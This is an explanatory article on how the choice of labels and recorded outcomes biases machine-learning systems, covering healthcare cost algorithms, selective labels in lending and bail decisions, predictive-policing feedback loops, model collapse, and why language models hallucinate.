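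The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

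Both results are possible because costs depend on the care patients receive as well as on how ill they are. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other likely reasons for the gap, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. An algorithm that predicts these costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are, even if it doesn't use race as a feature.

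To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new algorithms on the same features, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

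| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients in the group was almost twice as high with one label as with another. A developer comparing the three algorithms' accuracy might still have considered any of the labels acceptable, because all three algorithms found patients who were both costly and ill.

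Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the features and training process unchanged. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Because this result comes from existing records, it shows that the new scores matched illness better but doesn't show whether patients received better care.

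The new label counts only chronic conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, and Ceccon and colleagues point out that medical data reflect underdiagnosis where care is poor. If Black patients are less likely to get a diagnosis, the new label also understates their illness. Even a perfect measure of illness would not show which patients benefit most from extra help. Health systems assume that the sickest patients do, but training an algorithm to predict illness does not test that assumption.

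### Arrests in place of crime

Arrest records have a similar problem, because an arrest requires both an offence and a police officer who acts on it. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same number of residents, and 100 people in each commit one offence during a year. Police patrol the first heavily and make an arrest for 40% of its offences, compared with 20% in the second. The records then contain 40 arrests in the first and 20 in the second, so a system trained on them will rate residents of the first as twice as risky, although both groups offend at the same rate.

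Ceccon and colleagues note that American police tend to concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black people.

Relabelling is harder for crime than it was for health costs. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare costs with diagnoses and blood tests, but nobody has a list of the offences that police never detected. Convictions don't supply one, since they normally follow arrests. Missed court dates are recorded more evenly, because a court can track the attendance of everyone it released, however heavily police patrol their streets. But a system trained on missed court dates predicts absence from court rather than crime.

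### Asthma patients who survived pneumonia

A recorded outcome can also mislead when it is accurate and measures what it is supposed to. Caruana (2017) describes a study from the mid-1990s that compared several ways of predicting a pneumonia patient's risk of death, to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital and whom to treat at home with antibiotics. A neural network was the most accurate, but the researchers considered it unsafe and chose logistic regression, a simpler method whose weights people can inspect.

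Their concern came from another system in the comparison, which learned readable rules. One rule, which reflected a true pattern in the data, was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors considered these patients very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. The neural network had learned from the same data, but nobody could inspect what it had learned to check for similar patterns.

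*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that the labels were probably accurate, since there is no reason to think that anyone miscounted the deaths. The doctors needed to know each patient's risk of death if everyone received the same quality of care, but the records showed deaths under care that doctors had chosen partly on the basis of risk.

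Suppose a hospital gives intensive care to pneumonia patients who have asthma, and 5% of them die, but 20% would die if treated at home. Among pneumonia patients without asthma, 10% die with the usual care. A system trained on the hospital's records predicts a 5% risk of death for asthma patients and 10% for the others. Both predictions are correct as long as doctors keep giving asthma patients intensive care, and a test on held-back records will confirm them. But if the hospital uses the predictions to send its lowest-risk patients home, it will send the asthma patients, and their death rate will rise to 20%.

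The same predictions would cause no harm if they did not affect treatment. A hospital that wanted to forecast next year's deaths under its current practices could use them as they are.

Adding treatment as a feature would help only if the records included enough asthma patients treated at home. If doctors sent every asthma patient to intensive care, the records contain no outcomes for home treatment of these patients. If doctors sent a few home, those were probably the mildest cases, so their survival would make home treatment look safer than it is for other asthma patients.

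In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a *generalised additive model*, which adds up a separate, visible contribution from each feature. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, this model showed that the data also made chest pain and heart disease look protective. The old rule-based system had learned no rules about either, so the researchers had not noticed. They believe that the neural network of the 1990s had learned these patterns too.

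People can edit such a model by hand. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates this by removing the effect of asthma from a pneumonia model, which leaves asthma patients with an average risk. The paper calls this a conservative edit, because their risk should arguably be above average.

*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) objects that changing individual weights does not fix the main fault, which is that the model predicts something different from what its users want to know. An editor can also correct only the patterns that look wrong. If intensive care had reduced the death rate of asthma patients from 20% to 12%, the model would have rated them at slightly higher risk than the average patient. That rating would have looked plausible, so nobody would have had a reason to change it, but it would still have understated the danger of sending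 them home.

### When treatment stops before the outcome is known

Treatment made the doctors' fears about asthma look exaggerated, but withdrawing treatment can make a pessimistic forecast come true. Many patients who survive a cardiac arrest are in a coma when they reach hospital, and their doctors and families have to decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it because they expect no recovery, the patient usually dies, and nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered with continued support.

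Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 such patients in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. For 1,429 of them, or 57%, the record cannot show whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. The hospital had withdrawn or limited life support for some, and others had organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Counting all of these patients as failures to recover trains a system largely to predict when doctors withdraw or limit life support. Leaving them out means training only on the other 1,068, who may differ in important ways.

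For each unresolved case, the researchers also had estimates from three to five experts, who had reviewed a summary and judged the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues tested models against known outcomes in the resolved cases and against the experts' estimates in the rest. Models with a similar AUC on the resolved cases could give substantially different probabilities for the unresolved ones, so testing on the resolved cases alone would have missed the difference. Training their own model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on the resolved cases.

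Shen and colleagues do not treat the experts' estimates as true outcomes. If the experts are too pessimistic in the same way as the doctors who withdrew treatment, a model trained on their estimates will learn that pessimism. For more than half of these patients, the only available label is again a human judgement.

### Outcomes that exist only for those let through

*Selective labels* are outcomes that are recorded only for people whom an earlier decision let through. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between outcomes that exist but remain hidden, such as whether a patient who was refused a diagnostic test has the disease, and outcomes that never occur, such as repayment or default by an applicant who was refused a loan.

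Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from people with *thin files* (little or no credit history). The applications look the same in the lender's database. Loan officers approve 20 because those applicants have good references, which the officers read but do not record. Eighteen of the 20 borrowers repay. Half of the 80 applicants the officers refuse would have repaid.

- Repayment rate in the records: 18 / 20 = 90%
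- Repayment rate if everyone had received a loan: (18 + 40) / 100 = 58%

A system trained on the repayment records will give every applicant with a thin file a 90% chance of repaying. If the lender relies on this and approves the next 100 such applicants, it will expect 10 defaults and get 42. Testing the system on loans left out of training won't reveal the problem, because the officers chose those borrowers in the same way.

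This error favours the applicants whom officers usually refused, whereas a system trained on the officers' decisions would have scored them at 20%. Prejudice can cause a similar error. If officers demand stronger evidence from one group, the members they approve will be unusually reliable, and the repayment records will make the whole group look safer than it is. Loans that borrowers cannot repay hurt the borrowers as well as the lender.

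*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* considers filling in the missing outcomes with predictions as a way to measure fairness across all applicants. But if the lender uses a model trained only on approved loans, it will estimate that 72 of the 80 refused applicants would have repaid, and the estimated repayment rate for all applicants will again be 90%.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes two assumptions that allow exact answers. The first is that, among people with the same recorded features, approval is unrelated to whether they would repay. The second is that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. The unrecorded reference breaks the first assumption. If the officers had recorded it, the second would fail instead, because nobody without a reference received a loan. Recording it would still show the lender which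 applicants it had no repayment data for.

Without these assumptions, the records only set limits on the true repayment rate. If none of the 80 refused applicants would have repaid, the rate is 18%, and if all of them would have, it is 98%. Outside knowledge can narrow this range. If the lender knows from another source that between 40% and 70% of the refused applicants would have repaid, the overall rate must be between 50% and 74%.

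*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses such ranges in training. The method uses the real outcomes of accepted applicants and, for refused applicants, a cautious estimate of the largest error that the range allows. In lending experiments, it performed almost as well as a system trained on every outcome. Its guarantees hold only if the range contains the true rate, and a range wide enough to be safe may provide very little information. The paper also proves that training on accepted applicants alone can produce a model as far as possible from the one that complete data would give, a problem that matters more when a lender retrains repeatedly.

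D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same difficulty from advising a company that made very small loans. D'Amour could check whether borrowers the system would have refused had repaid, but there was no loan to check when the system would have approved someone the loan officers refused. The company could therefore count the bad loans the system would have prevented, but not the good ones it would have added. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair lending algorithms are for all applicants.

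### Comparing judges with predictions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will be jailed or released until trial. The judge has to predict what the defendant would do if released, but courts can observe this only for defendants who are released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares judges' decisions with the predictions of an algorithm trained on New York City records. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, so this was the study's main outcome.

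To deal with the missing outcomes, they relied on two facts: some judges are more lenient than others, and courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100. The two groups of defendants should be alike on average.

1. Take the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released. The court knows whether each of them came back.
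2. Use the algorithm to rank them by risk, and remove the 10 it considers riskiest.
3. Count how many of the remaining 80 failed to return, and compare this with the 80 whom the strict judge released.

The algorithm and the strict judge now each leave 80 people free, and we know every outcome in the comparison. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 failed to return, the algorithm chose the additional 10 people to jail better than the strict judge did.

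Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released many defendants whom the algorithm rated as very risky, and that stricter judges did not simply jail the riskiest of the remaining defendants. In a simulation of the whole city, following the algorithm's ranking reduced failures to return by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures. They found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities in jailing.

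The comparison between judges is valid only if case assignment is unrelated to risk and defendants behave the same way whichever judge releases them. It also tests a combination of human and algorithm, because the lenient judge has already jailed 10 people, perhaps for reasons not in the file. And it can only show what happens when an algorithm is stricter than the most lenient judges, not when it releases someone whom even those judges would jail.

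The citywide figures depend on a stronger assumption, because the simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues used released defendants with similar records to estimate how these people would have behaved. The estimate could be wrong if judges jailed some people because of something that happened in the courtroom, just as the loan officers relied on a reference that they did not record. The researchers tested how much such hidden information could matter and concluded that large gains remained likely, but the exact percentages are less certain than the finding that judges misranked some defendants.

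Judges may also have aims that the algorithm's label leaves out, such as preventing violent crime. A judge who jails a defendant with a low risk of missing court may be pursuing one of these aims rather than making a mistake. The researchers checked other outcomes, including violent crime, and found improvements in those too. A later analysis by Ashesh Rambachan, reported by Courthouse News in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics.

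### A randomised trial of a risk score

An experiment can replace some of these assumptions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, in randomly selected cases. The score uses nine factors covering the person's age and criminal history. A fixed formula turns it into a recommendation either to release the person on a promise to return or to require cash bail for release.

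The judge can mistakenly release somebody who then misses court or commits a crime, or mistakenly demand cash bail from somebody who would have behaved well without it. Only the first kind of mistake can be observed. Randomisation makes it possible to compare the total number of mistakes with and without the score, even though neither total is known.

Suppose each group contains 100 people, of whom *N* would behave well if released without bail. *N* is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because the assignment was random. Without the score, the judge releases 75 people, of whom 60 behave well and 15 don't. The judge therefore demanded cash from *N* − 60 people who would have behaved well, so the total number of mistakes is 15 + *N* − 60, or *N* − 45. With the score, the judge releases 74 people, of whom 60 behave well and 14 don't, which gives *N* − 46 mistakes. The judge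 makes one fewer mistake per 100 cases with the score, whatever *N* is.

In the real trial, the score influenced some of the judge's decisions but made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24.5% when the judge had.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the recommendations would have performed without a judge. They could not answer exactly, because nobody had followed the recommendations automatically. The judge decided 943 cases without the score, and in 284 of them the decision differed from the formula's recommendation. In 195 of these, the judge released the person and the formula recommended cash bail, so the person's behaviour is on record. In the other 89, the judge required cash bail and the formula recommended release, so nobody knows what the person would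 have done.

This is enough to set limits on how the formula compares with the judge. At best for the formula, all 89 would have behaved well, and the judge would have made 89 mistakes. The formula would still do worse overall if no more than 52 of the 195 people misbehaved, because it would have been wrong about at least 143 of them and right about at most 52, a difference of at least 91, which is more than 89. (This ignores chance variation and treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad.) Using more precise limits of this kind, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the formula alone made significantly more mistakes than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. Replacing the judge with a language model available at the time also gave worse results.

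These findings do not contradict the New York study, which tested something different. Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on local records and held the number of people in jail constant. The Dane County formula was simpler, and it recommended cash bail more often than the judge demanded it (in 36.5% of the 943 cases, compared with 25.2%). Many of its mistakes were unnecessary demands for bail, so a more lenient cut-off might have improved it. But it would also have recommended release without cash bail for more of the people from whom the judge demanded it, and the trial has no record of how they would have behaved if released that way.

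## What happens when a system's decisions become its next training data?

A lender that retrains its system on last year's loans is using data the system helped create, because the system decided who received those loans. A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which a system's decisions shape its next training data. Much of the research on these loops concerns *predictive policing*, the use of past crime records to decide where officers patrol.

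Suppose two districts have equal crime, and each morning the police send their only patrol to the district with more crimes on record. The patrol records one crime a day, and nobody records crimes in the other district. If the records start at 11 and 10, the patrol goes to the first district every day. After 100 days the records are 111 and 10, and the first district appears to have about 11 times as much crime. Checking the forecasts against the new records would find no mistakes, because every new record comes from the district where the system sent the patrol.

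### Patrols in proportion to the record

A less extreme rule divides patrols in proportion to recorded crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this rule as an urn of balls. Each ball represents a recorded crime, red for one district and black for the other. Every day the police draw a ball at random, send an officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

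When the two crime rates are equal, the first district's share of patrols settles at a random value, which follows a beta distribution set by the starting counts. With starting counts of 11 and 10, the final share averages 52%, but it has about a one in three chance of ending up below 42% or above 63%. If both districts start with one crime, every split is equally likely. More data cannot correct the split, because the early draws influence where the later data come from.

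When the rates differ even slightly, one district eventually gets all the patrols. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. Ensign and colleagues take the goal to be patrols in proportion to crime, which would give A 47.6%. But if A has 47.6% of the record, the chance that the next recorded crime comes from A is

(0.476 × 0.10) / (0.476 × 0.10 + 0.524 × 0.11) = 45.2%.

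This is less than A's current share, which therefore tends to fall. The same is true at every share between 0 and 100%, and in the long run A gets no patrols. The rule counts B's higher crime rate twice, once in deciding where to send officers and again in what they find there.

The proof assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go and that patrols do not deter anyone. Adding residents' crime reports to the data weakens the loop, since people can report a crime without a patrol nearby, but does not remove the error.

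Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding a larger share of records from the places officers visit most. If officers spend 90% of their days in one district, the system discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those in the other. If both districts have equal crime and officers discover one crime a day, 100 days produce 90 records from the first district and 10 from the second, and the system keeps about nine from each. This works only if officers sometimes visit both districts. Under the all-or-nothing rule in the first example, the system would discard every new record from the first district and have none from the second, so the counts would stay at 11 and 10.

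### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested a crime-forecasting algorithm, published by the company PredPol, on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, in that each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted risk nearby above the area's constant background rate.

For comparison, Lum and Isaac estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but recorded drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as other areas. When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, it targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

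An uneven record is enough to produce that result without a feedback loop. To study a loop, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the number of crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and included the extra crimes in its later training data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other areas then grew faster than it did with the original data. The simulation shows what the algorithm does if patrols find more crime, but Lum and Isaac assumed the 20% increase rather than measuring it.

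The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use predictions from an actual deployment. PredPol also objected to the choice of crime, saying that it did not forecast drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively (Mic, *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). This objection answers the claim about PredPol's product better than the general point, since another police force could use the same method on drug records.

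Ensign and colleagues used the Oakland data to test their correction. For the two areas with the most recorded incidents, estimated drug use implied that 56.7% of patrols should go to the first. With discovered crimes alone, the urn model sent every patrol to that area. Putting the same rates into the formula for an equal mix of discovered and reported crimes gives about 60%. When the researchers ran PredPol's algorithm 300 times for a simulated year, its patrol shares varied widely and did not settle at the right level. With the correction, the shares were still noisy but fluctuated around that level.

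### Does the loop need a sophisticated algorithm?

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, scattered simulated crimes at random over 1,600 grid squares and still found that hot spots developed. They attributed this to the choice of model, since the data contained no bias. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, point out that the simulation sent police only to the ten top-ranked squares, so some squares would have received all the police even if the model had rated every square the same. The hot spots also did not form when Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback, which suggests that the feedback mattered more than the model.

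Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers where past crimes were most concentrated. They used real crime records from Baltimore and simulated 300 days in eight settings, with 40 or 400 officers. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there. In half of the settings, the system also received reports of 40% of crimes.

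Both methods produced feedback loops. Averaged over the 300 days, patrols guided by PredPol's method detected the most crimes in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in five. But on the final day, patrols guided by a hot-spot map based on a year or more of records detected the most crimes in six settings. In some cases patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result, so the direction of a loop has to be checked in each city.

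### Evidence from real deployments

These simulations leave out deterrence. If patrols prevent crimes that would otherwise enter the record, the district's count falls and the system sends fewer patrols next time, so the loop corrects itself.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) found evidence of both kinds of loop in an American jurisdiction of more than a million people. Police there used PredPol to choose which 500-by-500-foot squares to patrol on each shift. In November 2019 they added two types of burglary to the crimes used for prediction, which changed the squares officers were given. The software also kept calculating squares based on the original crimes, so Jabri could compare squares that officers were told to patrol with similar ones they were no longer shown.

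Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, or nearly 30%. Reports of shots fired roughly doubled, rising by about 0.5 per 1,000, perhaps because officers heard more shots or residents were more willing to call. Both kinds of record were used to make the next predictions, and because the fall was much larger than the rise, the combined effect should have reduced a square's predicted risk. Traffic incidents, which police mostly discover themselves, also seemed to rise, though the statistical evidence was weak. A system trained on them could therefore reinforce its own choices.

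Jabri had data on where the software told officers to go, but not on where they went. Reporters whose investigation of PredPol appeared in Gizmodo had the same problem and could not tell whether officers had followed the predictions.

A randomised trial in Los Angeles provides further evidence against a harmful effect. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed three police divisions where officers were randomly assigned a map from either the algorithm or a human analyst each day. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the squares marked by the algorithm as in those marked by analysts, but the algorithm's squares also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

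The algorithm in this trial used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which come mainly from victims. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for arrests or for crimes that police have more discretion to pursue. The trial was also a poor test for a feedback loop that develops slowly, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same divisions. Any distortion that built up in the crime records could have affected both. The research also had a conflict of interest, since The Markup attributes it to PredPol's founders.

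Isaac (2018), who co-wrote the Oakland study, disputed the finding in *Human in the Loop*. After recalculating arrests per resident, Isaac found a statistically significant increase in arrests of Black people in the algorithm's squares, but not in arrests of white or Latino people. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because dividing by population cannot change the ratio of arrests on algorithm days to arrests on analyst days within one group. The significance test also appears to treat rates per 100,000 residents as counts of arrests, which can make a change in a few arrests look much more certain than it is.

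Using victims' reports reduces the influence of patrols on the data, but some communities report a smaller share of crimes than others. Semsar and colleagues describe an earlier simulation based on Bogotá, in which districts with low reporting got fewer predicted hot spots than their true crime warranted. Underreporting would leave this gap in the labels even without a feedback loop.

### Predictions that change what they predict

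A patrol system can distort its record even if crime stays the same, but in *performative prediction*, the population changes in response to the model. Suppose a website forecasts how many people will eat at a restaurant, and a higher forecast attracts more of them. With a forecast of zero, 40 people would come, and every two predicted diners attract one more. If the website starts at zero and then always uses the last attendance as its next forecast, attendance goes from 40 to 60, 70 and 75, and approaches 80. A forecast of 80 brings in 80 people, so retraining no longer changes the forecast.

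A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that result from its own use. It is not necessarily the best model, because another might have a lower error on the population that its own use would produce. Valdrighi and colleagues restate a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the framework: retraining converges to a stable model if the population responds weakly enough to changes in the model and the error measure meets certain conditions. In the restaurant example, raising the prediction by one diner must attract less than one additional diner.

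Retraining may never settle on a stable prediction if the response to predictions changes abruptly. Of the pneumonia patients with asthma discussed earlier, 5% die in intensive care but 20% would die at home. If the hospital sends them home because the model predicts a 5% risk, the next year's records show a 20% death rate. The retrained model then predicts a 20% risk, so the hospital returns the patients to intensive care, their death rate falls to 5%, and the cycle starts again.

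The theorem also assumes that the developer sees everyone's outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues drop this assumption by combining performative prediction with selective labels. Their central counterexample holds even if the population does not react.

For example, a lender might have 90 applicants from the north of a city and 10 from the south, all of whom would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number, a preference for southerners, which can be zero or positive. Zero is the best value, because any preference makes the predictions worse for the 90 northerners. But with even a slight preference, the lender accepts only southerners. They all repay, so retraining on their loans increases the preference, up to the highest value the model allows. Because the northerners never receive loans, the training data never include the repayments that would correct the model.

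The model is artificially rigid. A more flexible one could score the two groups separately, but it would still have no repayment data for the north. Valdrighi and colleagues propose training with a cautious range of repayment rates for refused applicants, which keeps the result of each retraining within a limited distance of what complete data would give. For a common type of model, this limit is proportional to the share of applicants refused times the average width of the range for them.

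### Training on generated text and images

Generative models can create a feedback loop even when they make no decisions about people. Developers collect training data from the web, where people also publish the output of earlier models. If each model learns only from the previous one's output, rare things tend to disappear from later models' output.

Suppose 1% of the 7s in a collection of handwriting have a bar, and a model reproduces this frequency exactly. If it generates 100 new 7s, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none has a bar. A second model trained only on those images would then have no barred 7s to learn from. Even if a few barred 7s survive, the next round of sampling can eliminate them. If each new model trains only on 100 7s generated by the previous one and reproduces their frequencies exactly, the barred 7s that began at 1% have a 99% chance of eventually vanishing and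 a 1% chance of replacing all the others.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called this degeneration *model collapse*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used its output to train the next model, and repeated the process. The rare parts of the original distribution disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly repetitive or irrelevant text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Keeping 10% of the original data in each round made the decline much smaller.

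Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that replacing the old data was the main cause of model collapse. In practice, new text joins the human text already on the web. The researchers analyzed both cases for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. If each generation's data replace the old data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the new data are added to everything before them, the error is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, so it never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial value. In experiments with language models and with generators of molecules and faces, keeping the earlier data also prevented collapse.

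An error that stays bounded can still be higher than with human data alone. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) found that when a fixed share of the training data is generated, even a small share can eventually stop the model from improving as the training set grows. This is compatible with the result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who showed that errors need not keep growing but did not show that generated data are as useful as human data.

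The predicted collapse has not happened in practice: language models have continued to improve through 2026, even though generated text is now common on the web. This fits the case where human data remain available, but developers also filter the data they collect, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributes. Models could still have lost rare styles, since this would barely affect their average scores.

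## How do language models reflect the choices recorded in their data?

A language model learns mainly from text that people chose to write and from people's ratings of possible answers. In *pretraining*, developers first fit the model to a huge collection of books, web pages and other writing. This produces a *base model*, which continues any text it receives. In *post-training*, they then turn the base model into an assistant using example answers and ratings in which a person marked the better of two answers. These ratings can strengthen, weaken or reverse patterns the model learned from the text.

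### Predicting the next word

Pretraining is supervised learning in which the label for each passage is the next word in the text. (Models work with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.) Because the error measure is log loss, the best possible output matches how often writers continued similar passages with each word, just as the best output for the ambiguous pen stroke matched how often people chose each reading. A model trained on text that mostly calls surgeons "he" will therefore give "he" a higher probability than "she" when the next word refers to a surgeon.

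How often a phrase appears in training text is poor evidence of how often the event occurs, because writers leave out what readers already know. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) found that web text mentions people murdering several times as often as people blinking. A model can partly make up for this by learning from other passages, such as a biology textbook's account of blinking.

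Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large text collections contain many factual errors, which base models may repeat. Their main result, however, is that base models can be expected to produce some false statements even if everything in the training text is true.

### Facts that appear only once

The result applies to facts that no rule can predict, such as birthdays. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once.

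1. The share of facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how much the text has missed. If 20% of the statements so far concern people mentioned only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next statement will concern somebody new. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.
2. If users ask about birthdays as often as people write about them, about 20% of the questions will therefore concern birthdays the model has never seen.
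3. For each of those people, one date is right and 364 are wrong, and the text gives no reason to prefer any of them. A model that names a date will almost always be wrong.

A base model's error rate on such facts is at least the share of training facts that appear only once, minus three corrections. These account for lucky guesses, the limited size of the sample, and *miscalibration*, the extent to which the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text. With 100 million training examples, 20% of them appearing once, the first two corrections lower the minimum error rate from 20% to about 18%.

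The errors fall mainly on facts that the training text never mentions, and the number of facts that appear in it only once indicates how many are missing. A model may well reproduce a birthday that appears only once. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved the original version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that tend to appear more than once, or on systematic facts such as sums. Invented references to books and articles therefore need another explanation, since most real publications appear in the text several times.

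A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but pretraining alone does not favour this, because text that mentions someone's birthday usually gives the date. Post-training could teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use discourage this. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right had a higher expected score. They propose telling the model, for example, that a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one gains 1. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. When they asked one leading model of 2025 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

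In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) observe that a scientific discovery is a statement missing from the training data, so a model that never goes beyond its data cannot make one. They assume that some unseen statements are more plausible than others because scientific fields have structure, which birthdays lack. If each plausible candidate has a one in five chance of being true, a model will produce, on average, four falsehoods for every discovery.

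Researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. The correct answers dated from after the models' knowledge cut-offs. The researchers varied the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Models trained on a larger share of such facts found more of the correct answers, and the variety of the training set did not explain the difference.

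### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can see how much a model depends on its training text by training one from scratch on writing from before a chosen year. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, argue that instructions cannot replace this method because they cannot remove the information about later events that a model has absorbed from modern text. Their group at the University of Zurich built Ranke-4B, a family of models with four billion parameters and cut-off years from 1913 to 1946. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes similar models for Polish from before 1918, puts Ranke-4B's training text at 80 billion tokens. The project's description, quoted in the online discussion *On what data is it trained?*, reports that the 1913 model names Balkan tensions or Austro-German ambitions as the gravest dangers to peace.

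Several larger models followed in 2026. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) extends the method to classical Chinese.

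Luo and colleagues tested such models on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They gave each model a description of an event with its year and measured the log loss, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. The loss rose around each historical model's cut-off and stayed high for later events, but was roughly flat for a modern model.

The models recalled few of the events before their cut-offs. Talkie's conversational version gave the right year and a correct account for 34.5% of them, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2%. A model may be unable to answer a question about an event even when the event is in its training text.

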